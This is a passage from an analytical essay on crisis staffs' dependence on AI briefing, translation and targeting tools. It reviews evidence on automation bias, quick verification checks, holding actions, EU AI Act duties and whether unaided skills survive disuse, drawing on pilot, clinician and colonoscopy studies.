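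### Sorting without recommending

A tool that finds, groups and orders reports but doesn't say what to do leaves the reasoning to people. If it stops, they have to find and sort the reports themselves, but they still understand the problem. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) argues for support that helps people weigh their own options, because even cognitive forcing explains only the machine's decision. In interviews for *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (2025), people making investment choices often felt that an AI's recommendations came too early and took away their chance to think independently.

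Relying less on the tool means staff lose recommendations that would have helped them. Mastrianni and colleagues tested this with 35 clinicians, who watched 12 simulated cases of injured children and had limited time to decide whether each child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. When clinicians saw an AI summary of the patient's information followed by a recommendation, their odds of deciding correctly were 1.8 times as high as with no AI, even though a quarter of the recommendations were wrong. The summary alone did not clearly improve their decisions, and neither kind of help slowed them down.

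This is good evidence against banning recommendations everywhere, but it isn't decisive. The difference between the summary alone and the summary with a recommendation was not statistically significant. The recommendation also appeared only at the end of each case, and in about a third of decisions the clinician had already answered. Answers given before that point were right 64% of the time when a recommendation was coming and 55% of the time when clinicians had only the summary. The recommendation can't explain this gap, because clinicians hadn't seen it yet. They may have waited for it on harder cases, or the gap may be due to chance.

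The late recommendation in effect had the clinicians judge first, and this took no extra time because they formed their views while the facts were still coming in. A crisis staff could copy this by letting the tool summarise reports as they arrive and hiding its recommendation until the duty officer has written their own.

Sorting can also do harm. One surgical resident in the study worried that a summary could put "emphasis on the wrong piece of information". A report ranked 200th out of 300 goes unread if the staff read only the first 50. Someone should open a few of the low-ranked reports each shift, which takes minutes and is the only way to find out whether the tool is ranking important reports too low.

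### Showing sources and their age

Each claim in the tool's output can link to its source document and show that document's time. Someone who reads "The north bridge is open (river gauge, 16:10)" at 17:30 can see that the information is 80 minutes old. Without the source and time, the claim would seem current. If the tool then fails, the staff know which documents to open first.

Links take up space and can make output look more trustworthy than it is. *AI Watchdog* cites research in which explanations made people more willing to accept wrong recommendations. Across five other studies with 731 participants, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than doing the task alone. A link to one line in a gauge log is easy enough to check, but a hurried reader given a link to a 90-page report will probably treat the link itself as proof. Links also have to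 open real documents, because a language model can invent sources.

### Holding actions

A *holding action* is a step that keeps a situation safe while staff resolve a doubt about the tool. Examples include the crisis cell's prepared message postponing the minister's call and the practised responses that Bainbridge wanted from plant operators.

A holding action lengthens the decision window, while all the other methods aim to reduce recovery time or the work that depends on the tool. The staff that noticed a silent error halfway through its 60-minute window needed 85 minutes in total. If a holding action had added 30 minutes to the window, the staff would have finished with five minutes to spare.

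The staff must agree on the holding action beforehand, including who may order it, how long it lasts and what ends it. They must also decide which mistake would be worse. If they doubt an AI summary that identifies a building as a military target, the holding action is not to strike. If they doubt a summary that predicts a flood, people could die if they wait, so they should begin moving hospital patients while someone checks the river gauge.

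Some decisions are hard to delay. A dispatcher who doubts a translated address can send a crew towards the caller's district while asking again, but that crew is then unavailable to anyone else. Delay can also be dangerous in a confrontation, because the other side may read it as weakness or use the time to prepare. If a government reports technical problems before every difficult call, people will soon stop believing it.

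### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act makes part of this approach compulsory for high-risk systems, which it defines mainly by their use. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or override the output, decide not to use the system, and stop it safely. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of robustness, which developers may achieve through technical redundancy, such as backup or fail-safe plans.

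The wording leaves gaps. It allows backup plans as one way to make a system robust but does not require them. People can know about automation bias and still follow a wrong answer, but Article 14 does not set a share of errors that overseers must catch.

The main duties for high-risk AI systems were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them. Systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as in emergency dispatch, now have until 2 December 2027, and AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, has until 2 August 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

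Many of the tools people use in a crisis will remain outside these rules. The Act excludes systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not cover a system like Maven even if a European army used it. Its high-risk duties also do not apply to the police, weather and call-centre tools that failed or came into use in England and the United States.

If European agencies used similar civilian tools, whether those tools counted as high-risk would depend on the task. The high-risk list includes software that classifies emergency calls or sets priorities for dispatching crews, so a system that flags "cardiac arrest", like the one in Sumter County, would probably count. A tool that only translates a call or a storm warning probably would not, and neither would a general assistant that a police officer uses to look up a club's past matches. Agencies will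 have to write their own rules for most briefing and translation work.

### What restraint gives up

Critics of restraint point first to speed. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that 20 people using Maven in the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps did targeting work that had taken 2,000 in 2003. It quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, as saying that AI can turn processes that took hours or days "into seconds". The paper argues that the armed forces should use such tools well beyond targeting. CSET published both this paper and the report that recommends limits. The two are compatible, since a commander can use a tool widely and still forbid it for a few tasks.

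Rivalry between states strengthens the objection. Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict* observes that states have already begun to build AI into their military postures, diplomatic toolkits and decision-making. A country that requires its officers to form their own judgment before consulting the tool may face an opponent that has no such rule and acts sooner.

Supporters of restraint can reply that Maven's efficiency also shows how much an army could lose. If the tool fails, 20 people are left with work that once occupied 2,000, and they will have to drop most of it. The comparison also measures only staff numbers, not the quality of decisions. A faster opponent shortens some decision windows but not all. The minister's call, for example, was at 15:00 whatever software the other government used. The objection about rivals' speed is much harder to answer in an exchange of missile strikes,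 because a force that takes ten extra minutes to check a warning may lose the means to respond.

The other danger is that staff will get round the rules, as they did with Copilot in West Midlands Police and with Claude at the Pentagon. Some people dropped out of BIT's experiment, and some disliked the forcing designs in Buçinca and colleagues' trial, in response to much milder demands than strict rules would make. If such rules push staff towards tools on their own phones, the organisation will depend on AI without knowing it and can't prepare for a failure.

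Supporters of restraint therefore have good reason to keep the list of forbidden tasks short and to provide an approved tool for everything else. An officer who can use an approved assistant to find and summarise documents has less reason to open another one in secret. Neither case tests this approach, because the Pentagon's order covered every use of Claude and the police force had no approved use of Copilot.

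## Whether people notice the failure in time

A fallback starts only when somebody decides that the tool has failed. Suppose a staff's fallback works nine times out of ten once they start it, but they notice only half of the tool's silent errors in time. The fallback then works for 45% of the decisions that need it. Making it work every time would raise that to 50%, whereas noticing three-quarters of the errors would raise it to about 68%. Barring the tool from some tasks helps with those tasks, but staff still have to catch its errors in the others.

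The one-half figure is a guess. Experiments since the 1990s give planners a better basis, because they have measured how often people catch a tool's mistakes. The participants were mostly students, online volunteers and doctors, and none of the experiments described here took place in a real emergency.

### When the aid stays silent

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick ran the first study to compare people doing cockpit tasks with and without a computer aid, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). Skitka describes the design in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes each. They kept a marker on a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a point on the map, and responded when a gauge moved into the red. Half of them had an aid that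 announced these events and recommended a response. The researchers warned them that the aid could fail, but said the gauges and map were always right.

Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Students with the aid missed 41% of the unannounced events, compared with 3% for students without it. The aided students also followed 65% of the wrong instructions, even though an accurate gauge or map on the same screen contradicted them. Nearly a quarter of the aided students followed all six.

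Overconfidence in the aid doesn't explain this very well. On average, the aided students thought the aid was right about 82% of the time, when it was right 94% of the time, yet they still didn't check it when it mattered. They also did slightly better overall, responding correctly to about 89 events compared with 84 for the students who worked alone. An organisation that tracked only average performance would conclude that the aid was a success and miss the problem.

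An unannounced event is a lot like a report that an AI summary leaves out. The summary doesn't look wrong, so nothing prompts the reader to look further.

Skitka then tried some remedies on another 144 students. Adding a second crew member did not reduce errors, which may be because that person also had multiplication problems to do. People in a crisis room usually have other work too. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction did not reduce errors either, nor did telling students that they must verify. Students who learned about the two kinds of error in advance followed fewer wrong instructions, about 2.6 out of six compared with 3.8 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events.

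### Experts with wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course that included training in evaluating AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the suggestions for three of the cases.

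*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that the physicians whose advice contained planted errors chose the right diagnosis in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the others. If the whole difference came from the three faulty cases, accuracy on those cases was about 29 points lower. About 70% of the participants consulted the tool, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the drop among those who read the bad advice may have been nearer 40 points. Part of the gap reflects the loss of useful help, though, because the comparison group had good advice. The trial can't show how these physicians would have done without the tool.

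Experienced people are better at catching wrong suggestions, but they still miss many. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they thought came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. All of them could see the mammogram, so they had the evidence to disagree.

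Evidence that seems to support a tool's answer can make people more likely to accept its errors. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered questions alone and then with a language model, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians who had been wrong accepted a correct answer from the model 77% of the time when a citation supported it, compared with 34% without such a citation. But physicians who had been right kept their answer against wrong advice only 35% of the time when a citation supported the advice, compared with 92% without one.

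A supporting citation did little to protect physicians against a wrong answer, though the citation may not have caused all of the difference. The physicians themselves judged whether each citation supported the answer, and those already inclined to believe the model may have read its sources generously.

The most encouraging result comes from a study of 236 future army officers at West Point, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026). The cadets had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly from the shape of its wings and tail. They then saw advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. In 2022, 702 members of the public from nine countries, similar to the cadets in age and education, had done the same task. When the AI was wrong on one of the easier pictures, the cadets switched to its answer an estimated 8.3% of the time,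 compared with 18.2% for the public.

So some people can resist bad advice even when they have only seconds for their first judgement. We can't yet credit their training, since West Point also attracts and selects particular kinds of people. The cadets could also compare each picture with a guide, and a dispatcher using a translation tool has no equivalent. The study didn't test whether cadets would notice something the AI had failed to mention, the kind of error on which Skitka's training had no effect.

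Cadets were nearly twice as likely to change their answer when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested. That is sensible as long as the adviser still performs as well as it did in testing, but a tool that has degraded since then will keep its good reputation.

All of these participants also had a complete question from the start. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised evidence on language models in diagnosis comes from fixed written cases or structured tasks, not from advice that arrives while the doctor is still talking to the patient. Like that doctor, a crisis staff usually receives new facts while reading the advice. This could make errors easier to catch, because a new fact may contradict the tool, or harder, because nobody has time to recheck earlier advice.

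### What haste changes

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* reports the best direct test of time pressure. Swaroop and colleagues asked participants to use a set of rules to choose a medicine for each sick alien, a logic puzzle with a definite answer. In the larger experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, either with or without countdown timers.

People with a timer over-relied on the AI's advice more when they saw it before answering than when they saw it after giving their own first answer. People without a timer showed no such difference. The result with a timer fits earlier experiments in which hurried people stayed with whichever answer came first, a tendency psychologists call *anchoring*.

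A smaller experiment with 159 people turned the timer on and off every five minutes. People who had worked under time pressure behaved much the same after it ended. If that also happens over longer periods, staff who accept the tool's answers all morning because they have no time to check may keep accepting them in a quiet afternoon. A shift leader could use the first calm half-hour to review what staff accepted in a rush.

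Swaroop and colleagues also found that people who relied too heavily on the AI in the first half of the session tended to do so in the second half. Personality tests predicted this overreliance only weakly. An organisation choosing who checks the tool's output is therefore better off looking at who has caught its errors before than asking who considers themselves sceptical.

How early staff consult the tool may also matter. Hou and colleagues cite studies in which people followed AI advice less blindly if they had enough time to decide after receiving it. In a 20-minute window, a summary that arrives after three minutes leaves time for a few checks, whereas staff who receive it after 17 minutes have little choice but to follow it.

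People may also have personal reasons not to question the tool. Michael Hay, a US Army research psychologist writing for the Modern War Institute, argues that a commander who trusts their own judgement and is wrong may look reckless, while one who followed the AI can say they used the most advanced tool available. He thinks combat makes this worse, because tired and overloaded leaders look for shortcuts. But nobody yet knows how strong the effect is in units under real stress, and Hay wants the Army to measure it at its combat training centres, including in units short of sleep.

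### A stress test for the user

Most of these studies measure how people respond to occasional wrong answers, not what happens when a tool that has been reliable for a while becomes unreliable and stays that way. Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, proposes a way to measure this and tries it on data from five public studies with 1,074 participants in all.

The measure compares people's performance after the change with their own performance before it:

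share of performance kept = success rate after the change ÷ success rate before it

A score of 1 means that people's performance didn't drop. Liu averages the score over the whole period after the change, so a brief dip lowers it less than a long slump. Any stretch in which people do better than before counts as 1, so it can't offset a bad one.

The clearest case is a chess experiment with 30 trials. For one group, the AI's advice was right 80% of the time for the first 20 trials and 20% of the time for the last ten. The measure used only how often the players' final moves were good, not their trust or attitudes.

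| Trials | Success rate | Share of baseline kept |
|---|---|---|
| 11–20, good advice | 0.696 | 1 |
| 21–25, bad advice | 0.208 | 0.30 |
| 26–30, bad advice | 0.328 | 0.47 |

The players kept a little under two-fifths of their earlier performance (0.385, the average of 0.30 and 0.47). They were beginning to adapt by the end, but slowly. Liu looked separately at 48 players whose earlier success rate was high enough to give a meaningful ratio, and only four (8.3%) got back to 90% of their baseline in the last five trials.

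The moves players chose before seeing the AI's advice did not get noticeably worse, so the damage came after they saw it. In the first five trials after the change, their success rate was almost exactly what they would have got by copying the AI every time.

Even a player who spotted the change at once and ignored the AI from then on would have scored below the baseline, because they no longer had good advice. The measure therefore combines the effect of noticing slowly with the effect of losing help. The share kept also depends on the baseline, and it rose to 0.443 when Liu used all of the first 20 trials instead of only the last ten of those.

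For a staff, the number of answers matters more than the number of minutes. A crisis cell may get only ten answers from its tool before a decision, and most of the chess players had not recovered after ten. The change in the chess advice was also unusually large. If a briefing tool goes from one error in 50 answers to one in ten, ten answers will contain only one error on average, and staff will probably take much longer to see a pattern than the chess players did.

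In three of the other studies, people gave an answer, saw advice and then gave a final answer. Liu picked out the cases where the advice was wrong.

| Participants and task | Right before seeing wrong advice | Right afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 244 people judging art | 51% | 34% |
| 223 people with dermatology experience judging skin conditions | 51% | 44% |
| 258 people planning trips | 47% | 46% |

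Poor final answers don't necessarily mean that the AI led people astray. The trip planners did poorly, especially on some of the harder tasks, but most of those who ended up wrong had been wrong before the AI's input.

In the fifth study, some of the 249 participants took a tutorial that helped them judge their own performance more accurately. Liu found that the tutorial did not improve their performance when the AI misled them, which suggests that judging one's own performance is a different skill from spotting the AI's mistakes.

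Liu, the sole author, reused other people's data and inspected them while developing the method, so the measure still needs a test on new data. The tasks were short and nobody's safety depended on them. The chess result gives reason to expect a crisis staff to adapt slowly, but not to expect it to lose 61% of its performance.

### Knowing that something is wrong, but not what

An automation surprise is easy to notice but hard to explain, and people under time pressure may accept the first explanation that comes to mind.

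Aviation Today describes a test with pilots on simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco. The cockpit's alert system announced an engine fire that did not exist. The researchers had reminded the pilots that five other indicators would help confirm a real fire. Almost all of the pilots shut the engine down anyway. Yet the same pilots later wrote that the alert alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that it would be safer to leave the engine running without other signs of one.

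In a separate experiment that Aviation Today mentions, 75% of crews with automatic fault-sensing equipment shut down an engine, compared with 25% of pilots with a paper checklist. In NASA experiments that Hay describes, crews with automated cues also talked less with one another before deciding, so they had fewer chances to hear somebody disagree.

Hou and colleagues describe awareness of a situation in three stages: perceiving the facts, understanding what they mean, and projecting what will happen next. The pilots perceived the alert immediately but misunderstood it. A duty officer whose translation tool refuses a message could make the same mistake. The cause might be one word in the message, a new rule at the vendor or an expired account. An officer who assumes the account has expired may spend ten minutes on the phone to the IT desk when changing one word would have worked.

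People using text tools probably react to a failure as pilots do, with surprise and a rush to explain it. Pilots can then check their other instruments, but this remedy works less well for a staff. An aircraft's independent gauges run all the time, while a staff often has to find an independent source after the doubt arises. However, text stays on the screen, and a reader can go back to it or put the tool aside for five minutes without risking a crash, so the staff's problem is then the deadline rather than the tool.

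As in the chemical plant plan, the duty officer can leave the diagnosis until later. The officer can retry once, reword the message once and then start the fallback. These steps are simple enough to rehearse, which matters under stress. Hou and colleagues cite a simulated cardiac emergency in which highly stressed paramedics still carried out their well-practised checklist actions, but their communication and their memory of the case got worse. A procedure that relies on clear thinking and good discussion is therefore likely to fail in an emergency.

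### Checks that take a few minutes

Staff can't check everything in a short window. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to an AI more as its output gets harder to verify, so staff may skip a long checking procedure entirely. Four checks are quick enough to be realistic. The times below are rough guesses and assume that staff have the documents and phone numbers to hand.

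| Check | Time | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A question with a known answer** | 1 minute | A tool that has lost a source or mixes up documents | A mistake anywhere else |
| **One claim traced to its source** | 2–3 minutes | An invented or distorted fact | Everything that the tool left out |
| **Back-translation** | 1 minute | Dropped sentences, wrong numbers, a missing "not" | Ambiguous words, tone, errors that reverse neatly |
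| **A second speaker** | 2–5 minutes | Most errors of meaning | Anything the speaker doesn't hear or read in the original |

When staff test the tool with a question they can already answer, the question should come from the material they are working on. They could ask what was in the latest report from the north bridge to check whether the tool has processed it, since a general question such as the capital of France would test almost nothing. A wrong answer is strong evidence of trouble, but a few right ones prove little, as do a few error-free briefs after a tool has been repaired.

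A variation on this check looks for omissions, which people are worst at noticing. Before anyone opens the summary, one person picks a report at random, reads it and writes down its main point in a sentence. If the point matters and isn't in the summary, the staff know the tool has left something out. As in the judge-first designs, the reader also forms a view before seeing the tool's version.

The most important part of tracing a claim is choosing which one to trace. If a brief makes 20 claims and one is false, tracing one at random has a 5% chance of finding it, and tracing three has a 15% chance. It is better to trace the claim that would reverse the decision if it were false. In the flood example, that is the claim that the bridge will stay open until 18:00. Tracing it provides little information about the other 19 claims, but the decision depends less on them.

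The person tracing it has to open the document and find the sentence. Physicians readily accepted wrong answers that came with supporting citations, and someone who already knows what a passage is supposed to prove will probably conclude that it does. It is therefore also worth asking someone who hasn't read the AI's summary what the source means.

Back-translation means translating the message into the other language and then translating it back, preferably with a different tool. If "Do not cross before 18:00" comes back as "Cross before 18:00", at least one of the translations is wrong. If the message comes back intact, the translation may still be wrong. Suppose an English flood warning tells people to keep away from "the bank", meaning the riverbank. A tool might translate "bank" into Spanish as *banco*, which means a financial bank or a bench. Another tool would turn *banco* back into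 "bank", and the English would look correct.

The same thing can happen with an incoming call. A Spanish speaker who says her brother is *intoxicado* may mean he has eaten something poisonous. If the tool writes "intoxicated", translating it back gives *intoxicado* again, and the dispatcher thinks the brother is drunk. Asking "What did he eat or drink?" works better than translating again. Back-translation can also raise false alarms, because a good translation sometimes comes back as clumsy English.

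The strongest check on a translation is another person who speaks the language, but it is also the hardest to arrange. That person doesn't have to be a qualified interpreter. A bilingual colleague can listen to one minute of a recorded call and say whether the tool's version is roughly right. Skitka's work on two-person crews suggests a risk, which is that both people may trust the same translation. To reduce it, the colleague should hear the original before reading the tool's English and should have no other task during the check.

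With 20 minutes left, a staff could reasonably spend four or five on checks, starting with whatever the decision depends on. A dispatcher with two minutes left has time only for the plain question. When there is even less time, nobody can check whether the tool works, so the organisation must have already decided how far to trust it.

### Dropping a tool that works

Distrusting a system when it is right can also kill people. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this and trusted their own mistaken judgement. A policy of distrusting the system would have made that mistake more likely.

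Following wrong advice and rejecting correct advice are hard to reduce together. In the art study, Liu found that the people who best resisted wrong advice tended to do worse when the advice was right. The participants with dermatology experience kept about 85% of their correct answers when the AI was wrong, but when they were wrong and the AI was right, they accepted its correction only about 10% of the time. Some of the apparent good judgement in these studies may be a habit of ignoring the AI.

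Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets rejected correct advice far more often than they followed wrong advice, at about 44% against 4%. The 44% is probably too high, because the analysis seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet, and a cadet who kept a correct answer in such a round would count as having rejected correct advice. The 236 cadets had five easy rounds each, and about 44% of those rounds came with AI advice, which makes roughly 519 rounds. The analysis covers 516, nearly all of them. The Vincennes incident shows that people do reject correct advice, but this experiment is weak evidence of how often they do.

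False alarms become a problem once staff check the tool regularly. Suppose it gives 1,000 answers, ten of which contain a serious error. A quick check catches eight of the ten but also raises a false alarm on 5% of the good answers, which is about 50. Of the roughly 58 alarms, only about one in seven is real. If staff switched to manual work at every alarm, they would usually be giving up a working tool, and each switch might use up most of the time available for the decision.

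A second, different check on those 58 answers would reduce the alarms to about nine, six or seven of them real, if it is as accurate as the first and makes unrelated mistakes. However, the staff would then miss three or four of the ten serious errors instead of two. Accepting those extra misses is reasonable when the fallback is slow and the decision is reversible. When a mistake could kill someone, one alarm should be enough to hold the action that depends on the answer, even if the staff keep using the tool for everything else.

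Once somebody has opened the source and found that the tool changed a number, the staff have no reason to wait for a second opinion about that answer. If an error is only suspected and there are enough people, one can start the manual brief while another checks the answer. A ten-minute check then wastes ten minutes of one person's time if the tool is fine, but gives the staff a ten-minute start on the brief if it has failed.

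## Whether unaided skill survives disuse

Once a duty officer has noticed the failure and started the manual brief, the plan depends on whether the officer can still write one. Those who favour relying on practised staff assume that a reasonable amount of practice will preserve the skill. Critics reply that no organisation will practise often enough to preserve it, and that people who join after the tool arrives never learn it. Most of the evidence comes from tests of experienced pilots and clinicians with their automation switched off.

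### What airline pilots had trouble with

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flight hours. The researchers took away different parts of the automation and counted errors big enough to matter on a real flight, such as straying more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude.

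The pilots could still fly by hand, although only two said they at least sometimes practised with all the aids off. Without the aids, they went off course on one of 48 assignments as they approached the airport area. They missed 15% of their speed targets and 10% of their altitude targets, compared with 8% and 2% on autopilot, but the differences were not statistically significant. They struggled more in the busiest phase, when they had to abandon a landing and climb away, missing 12 of 32 speed targets in one of the two hand-flying conditions.

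The pilots did much worse when they had to keep track of where they were. Without the flight computer, they had to navigate by radio beacons, which they had all learned in training but no longer practised. Fifteen of the 16 could tune the beacon. But seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, six then failed to fly the correct heading, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Four read an altitude from the chart, said it aloud and never descended to it. Only one pilot finished without any such error.

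The researchers also switched off the failure warnings and made some instruments malfunction. When the altimeter lagged, all 16 pilots said something was wrong. Five never checked the other altimeters, and all five strayed from their altitude.

Casner and colleagues had no results from before these pilots began using automation, so we can't work out from the errors how much skill the pilots had lost. Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer (1971), whom they cite, did measure forgetting by training pilots to proficiency, keeping them from flying for four months and testing them again. The pilots' hand-eye skills had survived, but their ability to recall procedures, picture their position and recognise abnormal situations had got significantly worse.

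### Briefing and translation are all thinking

This is bad news for a crisis staff, because writing a brief involves almost nothing equivalent to hand-flying. Casner told Inside Science that pilots without automation have to build a picture of the flight, rely on it and update it, which he called "flat-out intellectual work". Someone writing a brief does much the same, because they have to remember which reports have come in, notice contradictions between them and decide what to read next. An interpreter has to hold a whole sentence in mind while choosing words for it in another language.

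The comparison may exaggerate the danger for briefing, because officers read and write for other purposes every day, while the pilots never used radio beacons. Putting the steps of the job on paper also helps, but only partly. The pilots had charts in front of them, and their more serious errors came when they failed to consult the chart, work out where they were and decide what had to happen next. Having one person call out each step of the manual brief is therefore worthwhile, even when everyone has the written steps.

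Attention may help preserve the skill. About every two minutes, the researchers asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight, and those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors. Differences in attention accounted for roughly 30% of the variation in errors. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots may stay in practice by following what the computer is doing, and fall out of practice if they don't. But the study had only 16 pilots, and it is also possible that weaker navigators lose concentration more easily.

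If the suggestion is right, a staff could keep some of its skill by reading a few of the original reports while the tool summarises the rest. But Casner and colleagues doubt that people can stay attentive to a system that seldom fails.

### Colonoscopies before and after AI

Doctors performing a colonoscopy look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that installed AI to mark suspicious spots on the screen. The centres used the AI on some days and not on others, so the researchers could compare colonoscopies done without AI before and after it was installed. The 19 doctors had an average of 27.6 years of experience.

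In the three months before the AI arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). In the three months after, they found at least one adenoma in 145 of 648 patients (22.4%). The drop of six percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance, although its true size could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 points.

AI may not have caused all of the drop in detection rates. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. The number of procedures in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), said that the heavier workload could explain the drop. He also questioned whether such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months, and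 thought they might only have changed their habits. The two centres with the highest detection rates at the start fell the most, so part of the drop may be a return to normal after an unusually good period.

The results with AI also cast some doubt on the deskilling explanation. Doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, still below their earlier rate without it. Budzyń and colleagues infer that other trials may have overstated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors whose unaided work had got worse. But if the new patients had fewer adenomas, or the doctors were more rushed, detection would have fallen with and without AI. The drop remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex, although this adjustment can't account for doctors being more rushed.

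*Augmentation or erosion?* found no other study with direct evidence that clinicians lose skill after using AI. Two other studies looked for skill loss in colonoscopy and did not find it.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 procedures before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped using it. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2% of patients in the three phases. Those figures suggest no loss of skill, but a fall to about 23% is also within the statistical uncertainty. The AI had also not improved these doctors' detection while they used it, and if they mostly ignored it, its removal would have had little effect on their performance.

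Pedersen and colleagues suggest another reason for the different results. The Polish doctors did their unaided procedures while still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether. Any loss of skill might therefore be temporary. That would be somewhat reassuring for an organisation losing its AI permanently, but not for staff in an outage, who were using the tool an hour ago and have to make decisions within the next hour. The Norwegian averages could also hide a bad first week, because most of the doctors did about 100 procedures or more after they stopped using AI.

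A third study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), complicates that explanation. It followed one centre for three years after AI was introduced in half of its examination rooms. Detection did not decline in the rooms without AI, even though the centre was still using AI in the others. But the doctors may have gained enough experience over those three years to hide any loss of unaided skill.

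Together, these studies make a large, lasting loss of skill among experienced doctors look unlikely, but they don't rule out a temporary one. The Polish doctors may have lost skill or only become less attentive. The immediate result for their patients was the same either way, but the remedy depends on the cause, since a warning that the AI is off might restore a doctor's attention but wouldn't restore a lost skill.

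### When the tool does more of the work

How badly people cope may also depend on how much the tool was doing. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, a 2014 meta-analysis by Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and colleagues, examined this across 18 experiments. It counts a system as more automated if the system handles later stages of a task, such as choosing an action instead of only gathering information, or does more of the work within a stage.

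Johnson (2025) summarises the result as a trade-off in which more automation can improve routine performance and reduce workload, but people understand the situation less well and are less able to recover when the system fails. This supports the case for tools that sort reports without recommending a decision.

People who recover poorly in such an experiment may have lost track of events rather than lost a skill. Jamieson and Skraaning also doubt that experimental data can predict how people will perform in any reasonably complex system. Their objection is a good reason not to apply exact laboratory figures to a crisis room, but it gives no reason to expect the trade-off to disappear there.

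### After a language model is gone

Studies of language models often measure people's performance only while they have the tool. Liu and colleagues describe an experiment in which 453 professionals did writing tasks from their own occupations. Those with ChatGPT finished about 40% faster, and their work scored about 18% higher for quality. The experiment did not test how repeated use affects people's ability to write without the tool.

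Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) had people write essays with a language model, then took the model away. According to Margondai and colleagues, these people remembered their own essays less well and continued to underperform when they worked unaided. This is the closest parallel to a staff that loses its briefing tool. The poor memory may be as serious as the poor writing, because an officer who can't recall the 16:00 brief has to reread it before starting the 18:00 one.

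Margondai and colleagues see this experiment as part of a wider pattern, along with the Polish study and research on drivers who rely on satellite navigation. They acknowledge that several of the findings come from preprints or are correlational, and call the pattern "convergent rather than conclusive".

The Norwegian study and the three-year study found no loss of unaided skill, but both concern spotting polyps on a screen, so they can't show whether writing and analysis skills also survive disuse. In the chess experiment, players' own first choices didn't get worse either, but 30 trials are too few to expect chess skill to fade.

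### Experts, novices and learners

People can get the same result in a test of unaided skill for different reasons. Suppose three officers each take 70 minutes to write a brief by hand, when the plan allows 45. The first is an expert who used to take 40 minutes but has slowed down through lack of practice. The second is a novice who joined after the tool arrived and has never been taught to write a brief alone, or had to do it before. The third could not have written one at all a year ago, and has since learned much of the method by studying the tool's drafts.

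The expert should recover fastest, and a few practice briefs might be enough, provided they take place before the crisis.

Novices need proper teaching, because good results with the tool can hide how little they have learned. In the Norwegian study, the seven less experienced doctors found a polyp in 31.9% of patients before they had AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% afterwards. The last figure overstates how much of the gain they kept, because several doctors with low detection rates did very few procedures in that phase. Once Pedersen and colleagues allowed for differences between doctors, almost none of the improvement remained. The doctors had learned little from using the AI, though it had not clearly made them worse.

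Future pilots could have a similar problem. Casner and colleagues warn that their reassuring result about hand-flying assumes that pilots master the skill first, and may not hold if airlines reduce training in it.

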